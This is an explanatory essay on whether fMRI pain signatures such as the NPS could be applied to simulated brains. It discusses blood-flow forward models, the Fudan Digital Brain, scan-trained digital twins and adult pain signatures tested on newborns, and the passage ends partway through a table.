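An emulation can be read without measurement noise, and the signature response doesn't require adding any, since errors that average zero leave the expected value of a weighted sum unchanged. But in a forced-choice test, one of two noiseless runs will nearly always score higher, even if they differ only in a few chance spikes. A laboratory could guard against this by repeating each condition from slightly different starting states and checking whether the same condition keeps scoring higher. Simulated scanner noise would be useful for other purposes, such as comparing the emulation's reliability with that of living volunteers.

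The regression depends on the timing constants because x(t) usually contains a standard response curve. If the simulated blood reacts faster or slower than that curve, the fit is poor and the estimated activation is usually too small. The ten-second heat stimuli in the 2013 study would reduce this problem, since small timing errors matter less when stimuli are long.

Alignment would be harder for an emulation than for a volunteer in a scanner. Mapping a human brain's synapses would require preserving the tissue chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and reconstructing it from images. Preserved brains shrink and deform, but an MRI scan taken before the person's death would provide a reference for correcting this.

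### Errors that preserve the order and errors that reverse it

The result of a forced-choice test doesn't change if the blood model scales every activation by the same factor, but it can if the scaling differs between regions. In the invented three-voxel brain, whose weights are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, uneven scaling can reverse which of the two scans scores higher.

During painful heat, the three voxels have activations of 2, 1 and −1, so the classifier's response is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × (−1) = 1.5. Suppose a painless control condition mainly activates the second voxel, with activations of 0.5, 3 and 0. The control response is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.15, which is lower than the response to painful heat.

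Now suppose that the blood model multiplies the three activations by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.

| Condition | Correct activations | Correct response | Distorted activations | Distorted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 2, 1, −1 | 1.5 | 1, 1.5, −1 | 1.15 |
| Painless control | 0.5, 3, 0 | 1.15 | 0.25, 4.5, 0 | 1.475 |

The painless condition now appears to be the more painful one, and neither final number looks suspicious. The only error is in the assumed strength of each region's blood response; the neurons, the NPS weights and the arithmetic are all correct.

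One source of such differences in a real brain is the resting blood volume V₀, which multiplies the whole BOLD signal. *Mapping vascular network architecture in primate brain using ferumoxytol-weighted laminar MRI* estimates from neuron density that blood volume varies by about 25% across the cortex, and describes this as a simplified calculation. Variation of that size would not reverse the result in the example, since even with multipliers of 0.75, 1.25 and 1, pain still leads, 1.325 to 1.3125. But the margin is narrow, and other constants can vary too.

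Even an error in coupling strength that is the same in every voxel can reverse a close comparison. Suppose two voxels have equal weights, and stimulus A raises inflow by 50% in one of them while stimulus B raises it by 22% in both. The model gives a total BOLD change of 1.92% for A and 1.99% for B (about 0.99% in each voxel). With the coupling halved, the totals are 1.11% for A and 1.07% for B, so A now has the larger response. The BOLD response flattens out at high inflow, so halving the coupling removes a smaller fraction of one strong response than of several weaker ones. An error in V₀ that is the same in every voxel cannot reverse the comparison.

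The coupling might also differ between the two conditions. If blood responded only three-quarters as strongly to neural activity during painful heat as during the control, the painful response in the invented brain would be 1.125, just below the control's 1.15. *Modality-specific neurovascular coupling via layer-segregated arteriole networks* (Malescot, Malheiros-Lima and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) compared how neurons and blood vessels in mice responded to touch, nociception, feedback from movement and spontaneous activity. Different inputs widened different sets of small arteries, at different depths in the cortex. A model with one fixed coupling strength per voxel cannot reproduce this, which matters because a pain test requires a comparison very close to touch versus nociception.

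### Which neural activity should drive the model

An emulation offers more possible inputs than a living brain does. For the same run, z could be the spike rate, the total synaptic current or the activity of a particular type of cell, and each choice would produce a different scan.

Spikes are the easiest to count, but in monkeys the BOLD signal also closely follows fast rhythms in the local field potential, a voltage measured outside cells that comes largely from synaptic currents. Spikes and synaptic currents usually rise together, but inhibition can reduce spiking while adding to synaptic current. If excitatory currents in a region rise by 20% and inhibitory currents rise by 40%, for example, the neurons may fire less often. A model driven by spikes would then predict a negative BOLD signal, while one driven by total synaptic current would predict a positive one. Zhang and colleagues'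 simulation already calculates four kinds of synaptic current for its neurons, so using them would require little extra computing.

Several experiments have recorded neural firing and blood signals at the same time. In awake mice, Nunez-Elizalde, Krumin and colleagues (*Neural correlates of blood flow measured by ultrasound*, 2022) found that the blood signal followed slow fluctuations in the local firing rate (more than about three seconds per cycle) and followed the firing of probable inhibitory neurons particularly well. A forward model driven by smoothed spike rates is therefore a reasonable first attempt.

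Later work shows that averaging over all neurons hides differences between cell types. In *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026) implanted fine wires in five macaques and recorded 157 neurons during fMRI, while the animals sat quietly in the dark. The shape of a neuron's spikes roughly indicates its type. All 32 neurons with narrow spikes, which are probably inhibitory interneurons, became more active when the local BOLD signal rose. The other 125, probably mostly excitatory cells, split almost evenly between those that became more active and those that became less active.

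This does not show that the interneurons caused the blood to change, since they may only track the overall state of the tissue more consistently than other cells do. The recordings also came from small patches of cortex that respond to faces, in animals that were not doing a task, so the pattern might differ for pain. In these patches, though, a large minority of the cells fired less as the BOLD signal rose, which a plain average of spikes hides.

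The most useful result for an emulation comes from *Brainwide blood volume reflects opposing neural populations*, by Agnès Landemard and colleagues at University College London. They used ultrasound to measure blood volume in mice while thin probes recorded individual neurons. When a mouse became more alert and moved its whiskers, some neurons fired more and others fired less, and the two groups affected blood volume differently over time. According to the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026), the combined firing rate of all neurons predicted blood volume poorly, but a model with a separate response for each group did much better, and the same rule worked across brain regions and mental states.

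That is good news for the forward calculation, because earlier studies had suggested that each region might need its own rule. Regions seem to differ mainly in how many neurons of each type they contain. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons’ activity explains brain’s blood flow dynamics in mice* reports that neurons that fire more during arousal are especially common in the thalamus, while those that fire less are plentiful in the secondary somatosensory cortex. The NPS has mostly positive weights in both areas. If people resemble mice in this respect, a forward model that used the average spike rate would probably make different errors in the two areas, and regional errors of this kind reversed the toy comparison. Painful heat is also likely to increase arousal more than gentle warmth does, so the balance between the two groups of neurons would shift between the conditions the laboratory wants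 to compare.

In an emulation, one could sort the neurons by raising and lowering arousal and recording which ones fire more and which fire less. Each group would get its own coupling strength, and probably its own timing constants. This would work only if the emulation's arousal could change, which it might not without hormones or other slow chemical signals.

The mouse study also shows that a BOLD map discards information. Matteo Carandini, one of its senior researchers, told The Transmitter that it had become "harder to go backwards from blood to neural activity", because different mixtures of firing can produce the same blood signal. Applying the NPS to an emulation only requires calculating the blood signal from neural activity. But the NPS will give two neural states the same score if they produce the same BOLD map, even if only one of them involves pain.

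### What spikes alone leave out

Blood flow depends on more than spikes and synaptic currents. Glial cells called astrocytes wrap around small vessels and can widen or narrow them. Some rare neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes vessel walls, and in mice their effect on blood flow is far out of proportion to their number. An emulation that records neurons' connections and firing but not their chemical types couldn't give these neurons that extra influence.

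Neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of large parts of the brain, also act directly on blood vessels. *The neurovascular impulse response function* (2026) measured neuronal activity, blood and either norepinephrine or acetylcholine in awake mice. It describes the blood response as the sum of one part that follows the neurons' calcium and another that follows norepinephrine. Norepinephrine rises with stress and alertness, so it probably rises during pain. A spikes-only emulation would lack the norepinephrine part.

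Consagra and Lila describe the coupling between neural activity and BOLD as partly unknown, and as different between people and between regions of the same brain. Their method estimates it across the surface of the cortex from a resting scan. For a human emulation, a laboratory could scan the person beforehand and use the estimates to set the constants for each region, instead of using textbook values for the whole brain. The signature response depends most on how strongly blood responds, but a resting scan shows this less well than how quickly it responds, because a large BOLD signal could come from either very active neurons or very responsive vessels.

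Simulating vessels and glia as well would still require knowing their properties. A thousand simulated arteries with the wrong stiffness may be no more accurate than one equation with the wrong constant. It is more practical to run the calculation many times, using different plausible constants in different regions. If a condition scored higher in almost every run, that would be much better evidence than if it scored higher only with the default settings.

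### The dispute over BOLD and oxygen use

The fourth equation of the Balloon-Windkessel model also assumes that the fraction of oxygen extracted depends only on inflow. Oxygen use therefore rises with inflow, but by much less (about 7% for a 50% rise in inflow in the worked example). In the steady state, BOLD, inflow and oxygen use always move in the same direction, so the model can never produce a negative BOLD signal in a region that uses more oxygen.

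In December 2025, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues challenged this in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*. They used additional MRI measurements to estimate blood flow and the fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood in 40 people. Multiplying these by the blood's oxygen content gives the tissue's oxygen use, a measure of how much energy it consumes. The participants did mental arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, performed an easy control task and rested. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction.

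Where BOLD increased, the averages fit the standard account. During arithmetic, blood flow in these areas rose by 6.5%, oxygen use by 3.1% and BOLD by 0.37%. For the same rise in flow, the Balloon-Windkessel equations with the common constants give a similar BOLD change, 0.33%, but a smaller rise in oxygen use, about 1.2%. Epp and colleagues also found that resting tissue extracted 39% of the oxygen on average, which is near the common value of 34% and far from the 80% that Zhang and colleagues use.

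On average, the areas where BOLD fell during arithmetic showed no significant drop in either blood flow or oxygen use. In some of their voxels, BOLD rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic, so the two responses could be compared in the same tissue. Oxygen use rose by 3.5% when BOLD rose by 0.32%. It still rose by 1.7% when BOLD fell by 0.29%, although flow hardly changed. The proposed explanation is that tissue can meet extra demand by taking more oxygen from the blood already passing through. Deoxyhemoglobin then accumulates and the BOLD signal falls, even though the tissue is using more energy.

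It is physically possible for the BOLD signal to fall while blood flow and oxygen use both rise. The Davis model, an older set of equations, treats flow and oxygen use as separate inputs. If flow rises by about 5% and oxygen use by 23%, it gives a BOLD change of −1.3%. Buxton, Griffeth and colleagues (2014), in *Variability of the coupling of blood flow and oxygen metabolism responses*, found that variations in the ratio between the two changes strongly affect the BOLD signal.

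Researchers disagree about how often BOLD and oxygen use change in opposite directions. A 2026 reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, used data from 38 of the participants. Epp and colleagues had classified each voxel by the direction of the group's typical change in oxygen use, without testing whether that change was distinguishable from zero. When the reanalysis added this test, 77.2% of the voxels failed it, 17.4% could be classified as matching, and only 5.4% as opposite. The reanalysis also points to a simulation in which BOLD and oxygen use always changed in the same direction, but moderate measurement noise still produced apparent mismatches in about 40% of voxels.

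The results look very different for rises and falls in BOLD:

| BOLD change during arithmetic | Opposite, original analysis | Opposite, reanalysis | Matching, reanalysis | Not classifiable, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 31% | 0.4% | 26.0% | 73.6% |
| Fall | 66% | 14.6% | 1.7% | 83.7% |

In the reanalysis, oxygen use rose in almost all the BOLD increases that could be classified, but it also rose in about nine out of ten of the classifiable decreases. The reanalysis therefore removes most of the 40%, but negative BOLD responses remain a problem.

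Reviewers of the reanalysis raised a fair objection to its largest figure. A nonsignificant result could mean that oxygen use didn't change or that the change was too small to detect in 38 people. If oxygen use truly stayed the same in many voxels where BOLD rose, that would also conflict with the standard account. One reviewer asked whether some of the 77.2% arose because the reanalysis calculated the change in oxygen use differently from the original paper, which had chosen its method partly to limit noise. The MRI method may also mismeasure the amount of blood in some voxels and create false mismatches. Measurements with radioactive oxygen would be more direct, but they are expensive and require sampling blood from an artery.

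#### What it means for the negative weights

None of this undermines the use of the NPS in people, because a fall in BOLD can help predict pain whatever the neurons are doing. With an emulation, however, the laboratory starts with the neurons and has to calculate the BOLD signal, so it matters whether a fall in BOLD corresponds to less neural activity.

Epp and colleagues found many of their mismatches in the default mode network, which includes the posterior cingulate cortex, where the weights are mostly negative. Suppose neurons in the posterior cingulate become somewhat more active during pain while its BOLD signal falls. A faithful emulation would reproduce the extra activity, and the Balloon-Windkessel model would turn it into a positive BOLD signal. Multiplying that signal by a negative weight would lower the signature response.

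An error of this kind would tend to make pain look weaker than it is, and could do so even if the emulation had copied every neuron correctly. The evidence is indirect, since the participants were doing arithmetic and remembering things, not feeling pain, and oxygen use is only an approximate measure of neural activity. But the parts of the response that come from positive weights and rising BOLD signals are more reliable than those that come from negative weights and falling signals.

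A better forward model would calculate oxygen use from the emulation's spikes and synaptic currents instead of deriving it from blood inflow. It would also need an estimate of how much extra blood each region receives for a given rise in demand, which the two analyses disagree about for negative responses. In the meantime, a laboratory could report the contributions of the positive and negative weights separately. If the painful condition scored higher only because of the negative weights, the result would deserve little confidence. Leaving out the negative weights would create a different classifier, which would need its own validation in people who can rate their pain.

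## The Fudan Digital Brain: a scan-trained predictor applied to simulated neurons

The closest known precedent for running the NPS on an emulation comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor on a man's real brain scans and then applied it to scans computed from simulated neurons. The predictor estimated how pleasant he found a set of pictures, not how much pain he felt, but a pain classifier would get from spikes to a weighted sum in the same way. The predictions correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575.

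### How the model is built

The man scanned was Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. His scans divide the model into 23,863 voxels, each three millimeters on a side. The amount of gray matter in a voxel determines how many neurons it gets, and the whole model has up to 86 billion. Diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibers, estimates how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. It can't show which way the signals travel, and Lu and colleagues assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory.

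No scan of a living person shows the wiring inside a voxel, so for the cortex the team used a layered circuit based on the cat's primary visual cortex (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022, *The human digital twin brain in the resting state and in action*). The model's insula therefore has the local wiring of a cat's visual area. In the thalamus, brainstem and cerebellum, excitatory and inhibitory neurons connect at random within each voxel.

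The neurons are the same simple type as those in Eon's virtual fly. Each receives about 1,000 connections in the cortex and subcortex and 100 in the brainstem and cerebellum, while a real neuron may receive 10,000. The model leaves out signal delays, learning and many kinds of receptor. Even so, it needs 14,012 graphics processors, and one simulated second takes 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fire. A ten-second heat stimulus like those in the 2013 pain study would take 11 to 20 minutes to simulate.

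### Fitting the neurons to the scans

Lu and colleagues inferred the strengths of Feng's synapses from his BOLD signal rather than measuring them. They used an ensemble Kalman filter, a method also used in weather forecasting.

1. Run many copies of the model, with slightly different synaptic strengths, for 0.8 seconds, which is the time between two scans.
2. Compute each copy's BOLD signal from its spike rates, using the Balloon-Windkessel equations.
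3. Compare the results with Feng's real signal in each voxel, and shift the synaptic strengths toward values that would have come closer.
4. Repeat with the next scan.

The model has trillions of synapses, far too many to estimate one by one. The team assumed that synaptic strengths follow a shared distribution for neurons of the same type in the same voxel or cortical layer. They estimated these distributions in a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used them to set the synaptic strengths in the full-size network.

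While Feng rested in the scanner, the simulated and real BOLD signals correlated at 0.93 on average across all voxels. This correlation measures fit and is weak evidence of predictive ability, because the filter corrected the model at every scan using the same signal the model was then scored against. A high correlation was to be expected, since the filter made a new estimate for each voxel at each of the session's 400 scans, giving the model at least as many adjustable values as measurements to match.

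The picture task was a harder test. Feng looked at a picture for three seconds, then had four seconds to rate its pleasantness from 0 to 10. The model has no eyes, so Lu and colleagues used the filter again, this time only on the calcarine cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex. They estimated the input currents that would make the simulated calcarine neurons reproduce Feng's BOLD signal there, and injected those currents. Everywhere else, they kept the synaptic strengths set from the resting scans, and activity arrived only by spreading through the network.

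| Condition and area | Correlation with the real signal | Fitted to the same scans? |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, whole brain | 0.93 | Yes |
| Pictures, primary visual cortex | About 0.98 | Yes |
| Pictures, whole brain | 0.53 | Only in the visual cortex |
| Pictures, cerebellum | 0.79 | No |
| Pictures, subcortex | 0.37 | No |
| Pictures, brainstem | 0.35 | No |

The 0.53 is more informative than the 0.93 because most of the 0.53 did not come from fitting the model to the task. Regions with stronger fiber connections to the visual cortex also matched better (connection strength and match correlated at 0.678), which suggests that the measured fibers influence the simulated activity.

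The result is still hard to judge because signals in a real brain tend to rise and fall together, and the team had smoothed the scans and filtered out fast changes, which makes high correlations easier to get. A useful baseline would be the correlation between each voxel's real signal and the real signal in the visual cortex. If that were already close to 0.5, simulating billions of neurons would have added little.

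The match also seems to depend on how many brain regions are fitted to the scan. In the 2022 account, Lu and colleagues fitted two more areas during the task, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe, and the average correlation was 0.73. The two versions differ in other ways, so the extra areas may not explain the whole gap. But the Fudan group found a similar pattern at rest, in a related model of the cortex and subcortex with one billion neurons. The average correlation was 0.49 when they fitted only the thalamus, and 0.67 when they added four more regions, including the insula.

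The two lowest figures in the table, for the subcortex and the brainstem, matter most for pain. The subcortex includes the thalamus, where the NPS has mostly positive weights. The brainstem includes the periaqueductal gray, which helps control pain and also contributes to the signature. This region is only a few millimeters thick, so the Fudan team's six-millimeter smoothing blends its signal with that of its neighbors. If someone computed the Digital Brain's NPS response, some of the most relevant activations would come from the areas where the model is least like Feng.

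### The rating test

For each of 30 trials, Lu and colleagues estimated one activation map from Feng's real BOLD signal and another from the simulated signal, using the same regression and standard response curve. They then trained a linear model on the real maps and his ratings with LASSO, the penalized regression that Wager and colleagues used to build the NPS, and applied the model's weights to the simulated maps.

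The correlation of 0.575 means that the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in Feng's ratings. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.688 is too narrow. By the standard formula, it covers only one standard error on either side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence. A 95% interval for 30 trials runs from about 0.27 to 0.77. The result is still very unlikely to be chance, but the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger than 0.575.

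The test shows at least that domain shift doesn't have to ruin this kind of transfer. Weights learned from real fMRI data gave sensible output on blood signals calculated from simulated spikes, despite unusual blood-flow constants and a badly simplified brain. But the conditions were favorable, because the real and simulated maps belonged to the same man and covered the same voxels. The NPS weights come from other people, so applying them would also mean dealing with differences in anatomy.

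#### Were these new pictures?

The paper doesn't describe testing the predictor on pictures left out of its training. Such a test matters because there are thousands of voxels and only 30 ratings. LASSO can give nonzero weights to as many as 30 voxels, which may be enough to reproduce all the ratings almost exactly, even if those voxels have nothing to do with pleasantness.

If the weights had memorized the ratings in this way, the correlation would be positive even if the predictor were useless for new pictures. The simulated map for each picture resembles the real one because the simulation's input came from the same scan, so the weights would return something close to the memorized rating.

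The 2022 version was stricter about this. Three people rated 17 pictures each, and the team predicted each rating with weights trained on the others. The correlation was 0.58, almost the same as in 2024. The team also left the input areas out of the predictor, so the predicted ratings couldn't come directly from voxels they had fitted to the scan. For the other two people, they used the visual input inferred from Feng's scans, which makes the test more like a real transfer between brains.

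That is somewhat reassuring, but the description leaves it unclear whether the training maps were real or simulated. If they were simulated, the test involved no transfer from real scans. People also largely agree about which pictures are pleasant, so a predictor could do fairly well on all three by picking up something about the pictures.

#### What the injected signal already contained

Emotional pictures usually produce a stronger response in the visual cortex than neutral ones, partly because other areas send signals back to it. The BOLD signal in Feng's calcarine cortex may therefore have contained traces of how he felt about each picture. If so, the filter would have turned those traces into input currents, and the simulated brain would only have had to pass them on, without evaluating anything itself.

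The team could rule this out by calculating the input from the picture itself, with a model of the eye and the early visual pathway. They could also scramble the brain model's long-range connections and repeat the test. If the scrambled network predicted the ratings equally well, the information must have been in the injected currents.

An experiment on pain would make this problem worse. The natural input areas would be the posterior insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex, both important to the NPS. If a laboratory scanned Feng during painful heat and adjusted the currents in those areas until the simulated BOLD signal matched, the signature response would be high. But it would be high only because the laboratory had copied a scan of a man in pain into the voxels with the most weight in the signature. Excluding those voxels, as the team did with the input areas in 2022, would remove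 much of the signature.

The alternative is to inject the signal earlier, where fibers from the spinal cord enter the brainstem, and let the network carry it to the cortex. That would be a real test, but it would depend on brainstem and thalamic circuits that the Digital Brain wires at random.

### Many spike patterns, one blood signal

Even if the simulation matched Feng's scans perfectly, the wrong cells might be firing, because different patterns of activity can produce the same BOLD signal. This problem is called degeneracy. The Digital Brain computes a voxel's BOLD signal from its average spike rate, so any two patterns with the same average in each voxel at every moment produce the same simulated scan.

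In the model, about 80% of a voxel's neurons are excitatory and 20% are inhibitory. The table shows three invented states of one voxel.

| Excitatory neurons | Inhibitory neurons | Average spike rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 spikes per second | 10 spikes per second | 10 |
| 5 spikes per second | 30 spikes per second | 10 |
| 12 spikes per second | 2 spikes per second | 10 |

All three voxels give the same BOLD signal, but they would affect the rest of the brain differently. Only excitatory neurons send long-range connections in this model, so the voxel in the middle row sends out half as many spikes as the one in the top row.

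Even when the firing rate of each neuron type is known, the scan doesn't show which neurons are firing. In a pool of only 1,000 neurons, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways for ten of them to fire in the same millisecond. If some neurons in a voxel respond to painful heat and others to gentle touch, swapping their activity would leave the BOLD signal unchanged.

Fitting a model to the scan cannot resolve this, and it can hide mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the blood model has half the true coupling strength. The filter will compensate by doubling the extra firing, so the simulated BOLD signal will match the real one even though every active neuron is firing too much.

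The Fudan project contains several examples of degeneracy. In 2022, the team adjusted the strength of one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse type and reached a resting correlation of 0.90. In 2024, they adjusted only the excitatory type and reached 0.93. They could not tell from the BOLD signal which choice was closer to Feng's brain. They also report that the 200-million-neuron network and much larger ones give highly consistent BOLD signals, so the scan hardly constrains the number of neurons.

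A virtual lesion in the related model of cortex and subcortex is more worrying. The group cut the connections from the primary visual cortex to both main pathways that carry visual information onward, damage that would leave a person almost blind, and ran the picture task. The correlation with the real signal fell from 0.49 to 0.41 in the hippocampus but hardly changed across the cortex and subcortex as a whole.

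The wiring matters, since the same group found that the match at rest got steadily worse as they replaced more long-range connections with local ones. A good fit to BOLD rules out some wrong brains but leaves many others possible.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the simulated visual cortex a 50-millisecond pulse of current. Firing rates and local voltages changed in many regions, but over the following 0.8 seconds the BOLD signal changed almost nowhere outside the visual cortex. This is partly because blood flow responds slowly, so a longer recording might have shown more.

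Some checks don't rely on BOLD. In the resting model, the primary visual cortex had the highest firing rate and the posterior cingulate the lowest, and the team cites scans of the brain's energy use as consistent with this. The low rate in the posterior cingulate is odd, because such scans usually show it to be among the areas that use the most energy at rest. Even accurate regional averages can't show whether the right neurons are active within a region.

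Lu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting BOLD at the voxel level provides only limited validation of the model. This limitation is severe for a pain classifier. A model fitted to a scan of someone in pain will get roughly the same signature response as that person did, whether or not its active neurons have anything to do with pain, so the response would describe the person who was scanned rather than the model.

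### Why measured wiring would make a better test

An emulation built from a map of a brain's actual synapses would avoid this circularity. Measured connections and cell properties would determine how its neurons fire, and no BOLD data would be used to build it. The simulated scan would then be a real prediction, which a laboratory could compare with scans taken while the person was alive.

Suppose the person had been scanned during painful heat, and the emulation's BOLD signal matched the scan in most voxels. Degeneracy would remain, since an emulation with the wrong cells firing could in principle give the same map. But no filter would have adjusted the emulation to make its errors cancel, so a badly wrong emulation would be very unlikely to match in tens of thousands of voxels, especially if it also matched under new conditions, such as a different kind of stimulus or a dose of painkiller.

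The laboratory would still need constants for the blood-flow equations. It should fix them from the person's resting scans before making the comparison during pain, so that it can't adjust them until the scans agree. If it also adjusted the synapses, it would have the same problem as the Fudan team.

The comparison isn't possible yet for any mammal. The closest thing is the piece of mouse visual cortex reconstructed by the MICrONS project. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast episode from Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex developed by Andreas Tolias, a MICrONS leader. The twin is a neural network trained on recordings of individual neurons. These recordings constrain single cells in a way that BOLD can't, but the twin is still a model fitted to activity, and it covers only vision.

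### Digital twins trained on scans

Several recent projects with names like "digital brain" or "digital twin" train an AI model to predict brain scans directly, rather than simulating a network of neurons. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*, from March 2026, presents a model that predicts how the human brain responds to complex stimuli. Predicting a scan doesn't require simulating neurons, and a model trained on enough data may well do it better than the Digital Brain does.

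Anyone could calculate a signature response from such a predicted scan if it covered the right voxels. A high response would predict that a person in that situation would show the pain pattern. It wouldn't be evidence of pain in the model, just as a program can accurately predict someone's heart rate without having a pulse. Reading all the model's internal variables wouldn't help much either, because they don't correspond to neurons.

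*Spike-based Digital Brain* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that converts fMRI signals into trains of spikes and learns how activity in some regions drives activity in others. The model predicts brain activity and helps to classify epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease. Its name can be misleading here, because the spikes encode the scan and don't come from cells. It would therefore make no sense to run them through a blood-flow model.

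The most ambitious of these projects is at Stanford. On November 2, 2026, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, whereas Lu and colleagues fitted their synapses to a few minutes of resting data. Private donors are paying for the project, and the article reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness.

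Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes two kinds of recording. A 7 tesla scanner will measure BOLD at a scale of about a millimeter, and wearable sensors will track the brain's magnetic field millisecond by millisecond. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced.

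The project's super-resolution modeling hypothesis assumes that degeneracy can be overcome. It holds that a model that has to match detailed scans, fast magnetic recordings and people's behavior all at once will produce an even finer picture of brain activity, one that rivals what implanted electrodes could record.

This argument has some merit, because each new kind of data rules out activity patterns that the others allow. In the invented voxel above, the three states have the same average spike rate but different balances of excitation and inhibition, and magnetic recordings might help to distinguish them. Behavioral data could narrow the possibilities further, since a model that has to do what people do may need to process information in similar ways. Networks trained only to recognize objects have developed internal responses that predict those of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex surprisingly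 well.

It seems less likely to work at the level of individual cells. BOLD and magnetic sensors outside the head both pick up the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. Swapping the activity of two neighboring cells would usually not detectably change either measurement, and it might not change behavior in any task the volunteers performed. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For pain, they would also need data from volunteers in pain, because a model trained on films and conversation would be unlikely to develop the right activity for a burned hand.

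## Newborns, mice and flies: the signature on brains it was not trained on

Lu and colleagues moved their predictor only between maps of the same man. The NPS might have to work on a brain that differs in structure, chemistry or even species from those of the volunteers it was trained on. Researchers have already tried something similar with newborn babies, whose brains have the same main parts as an adult's but are much less developed. Like an emulated mouse, a baby can't rate its pain.

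### Adult signatures on newborn brains

Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, scanned ten adults and 37 healthy full-term newborns in Oxford. The babies, three or four days old on average, were split into group A (15) and group B (22) because the team got a new scanner partway through. Staff fed and wrapped each baby, and when it lay still, a researcher pressed a pinprick device against its left foot with a force of 64 or 128 millinewtons, roughly the weight of 7 or 13 grams. The adults also received 256 and 512 millinewtons. Everyone got ten pinpricks at each force, at least 25 seconds apart.

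The adults rated the 128-millinewton pinprick as mildly painful, from 0.1 to 2.9 out of 10. Pinpricks of this strength don't visibly distress babies, but they trigger reflexes and a weaker version of the electrical brain response to a heel-prick blood test.

To adapt the method to babies, the team aligned a template of the newborn brain with the standard adult brain, which gave every weight a position in the infant brain. They estimated the activations with a blood-response curve that other researchers had measured in newborns. They then compared each activation map with the signature using cosine similarity, which does not depend on the overall size of the response.

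They applied the stimulus intensity independent pain signature-1 (SIIPS1) alongside the NPS. SIIPS1 was trained on the variation in pain ratings that stimulus strength and the NPS leave unexplained, and it partly reflects what people expect. Volunteers rated the same medium heat 5.1 on average after a cue for high pain and 3.4 after a cue for low pain. The SIIPS1 response accounted for part of this difference, but the NPS response did not.

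The table shows the results at 128 millinewtons. A match means that the group's average activity changed in the direction the weights predict.

| Signature | Adults | Infant group A | Infant group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPS, whole | Match | Match (p = 0.048) | Match (p = 0.001) |
| NPS, regions with positive weights | Match | Match | Match |
| NPS, regions with negative weights | Weak match | Reversed | Reversed |
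| SIIPS1, whole | Match | Reversed | No match |

Activity in the insula and somatosensory cortex rose in babies as it did in adults. But in several regions with negative weights in the NPS, including the inferior parietal lobule and the lateral occipital cortex toward the back of the brain, activity fell in adults and rose in babies. A similar reversal was the main reason SIIPS1 failed to match. So its failure is only weak evidence that babies lack the expectations it reflects, since whatever reversed activity in the negative regions of the NPS may also have done so in those of SIIPS1.

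The babies' matches were very weak, with average cosines of 0.008 to 0.018, where 1 is a perfect match. But the adults' averages at the same two forces were only 0.012 to 0.024, so mild stimuli and noisy scans probably explain the low values better than age does. Ten pinpricks per force are also far fewer than the 60 or so trials the NPS needs to measure one person reliably.

A laboratory would often want to know which of two stimuli hurts an emulation more, and the infant evidence is weaker on this question. The NPS response was higher at 128 than at 64 millinewtons in both groups, but neither difference was statistically significant. The increase was significant only when the team pooled all the babies and looked at just the regions with positive weights (p = 0.034).

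The babies received no harmless touch for comparison, so they may have been responding partly to touch itself. Duff and colleagues also checked four control signatures, including those for social rejection and negative emotion, but only in the adults. Baxter, Moultrie and colleagues (2021), in *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis*, partly filled this gap by scanning 18 newborns. The NPS again matched the babies' brain responses, while the social-rejection signature and patterns linked to attention, unpleasantness, salience and arousal did not. Both studies come from the same research group and may share some babies.

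Baxter and colleagues also found that the NPS matched best in the babies whose brains responded most strongly overall (a correlation of 0.77). The size of the babies' brain fluctuations at rest predicted 42% of the variation in the NPS match. A baby with a high NPS response may therefore feel more pain, or its blood signal may just fluctuate more in general. The same doubt would arise when comparing two emulations.

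Different measures disagree about how babies compare with adults. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015), a pinprick of 128 millinewtons activated 14% of voxels in babies but less than 1% in adults. In adults, a pinprick of 512 millinewtons activated 9%. This suggests that babies are much more sensitive, but by Duff and colleagues' cosines, the two age groups responded about equally to the same force. Babies can't rate their pain, so nobody can say which comparison is closer to what they feel.

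### Why the negative regions might have reversed

Duff and colleagues give several possible reasons for the reversal. One is that the babies' blood response might be immature, as it is in young rats. Their neurons could then have behaved like an adult's even though their blood response did not. The team's infant response curve reduces this problem, but it came from the somatosensory cortex, and blood in the parietal and occipital regions might respond differently.

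The difference could also lie in the neurons. A newborn's brain has many extra connections that later disappear, and its main system for inhibiting neurons may not yet work well. Babies may also lack the expectation, motivation and understanding of context that shape an adult's pain. An adult in the scanner, for example, knows what the pinprick is and that it will soon be over.

| Explanation | Neurons in the reversed regions | What the baby might feel | Similar problem in an emulation |
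|---|---|---|---|
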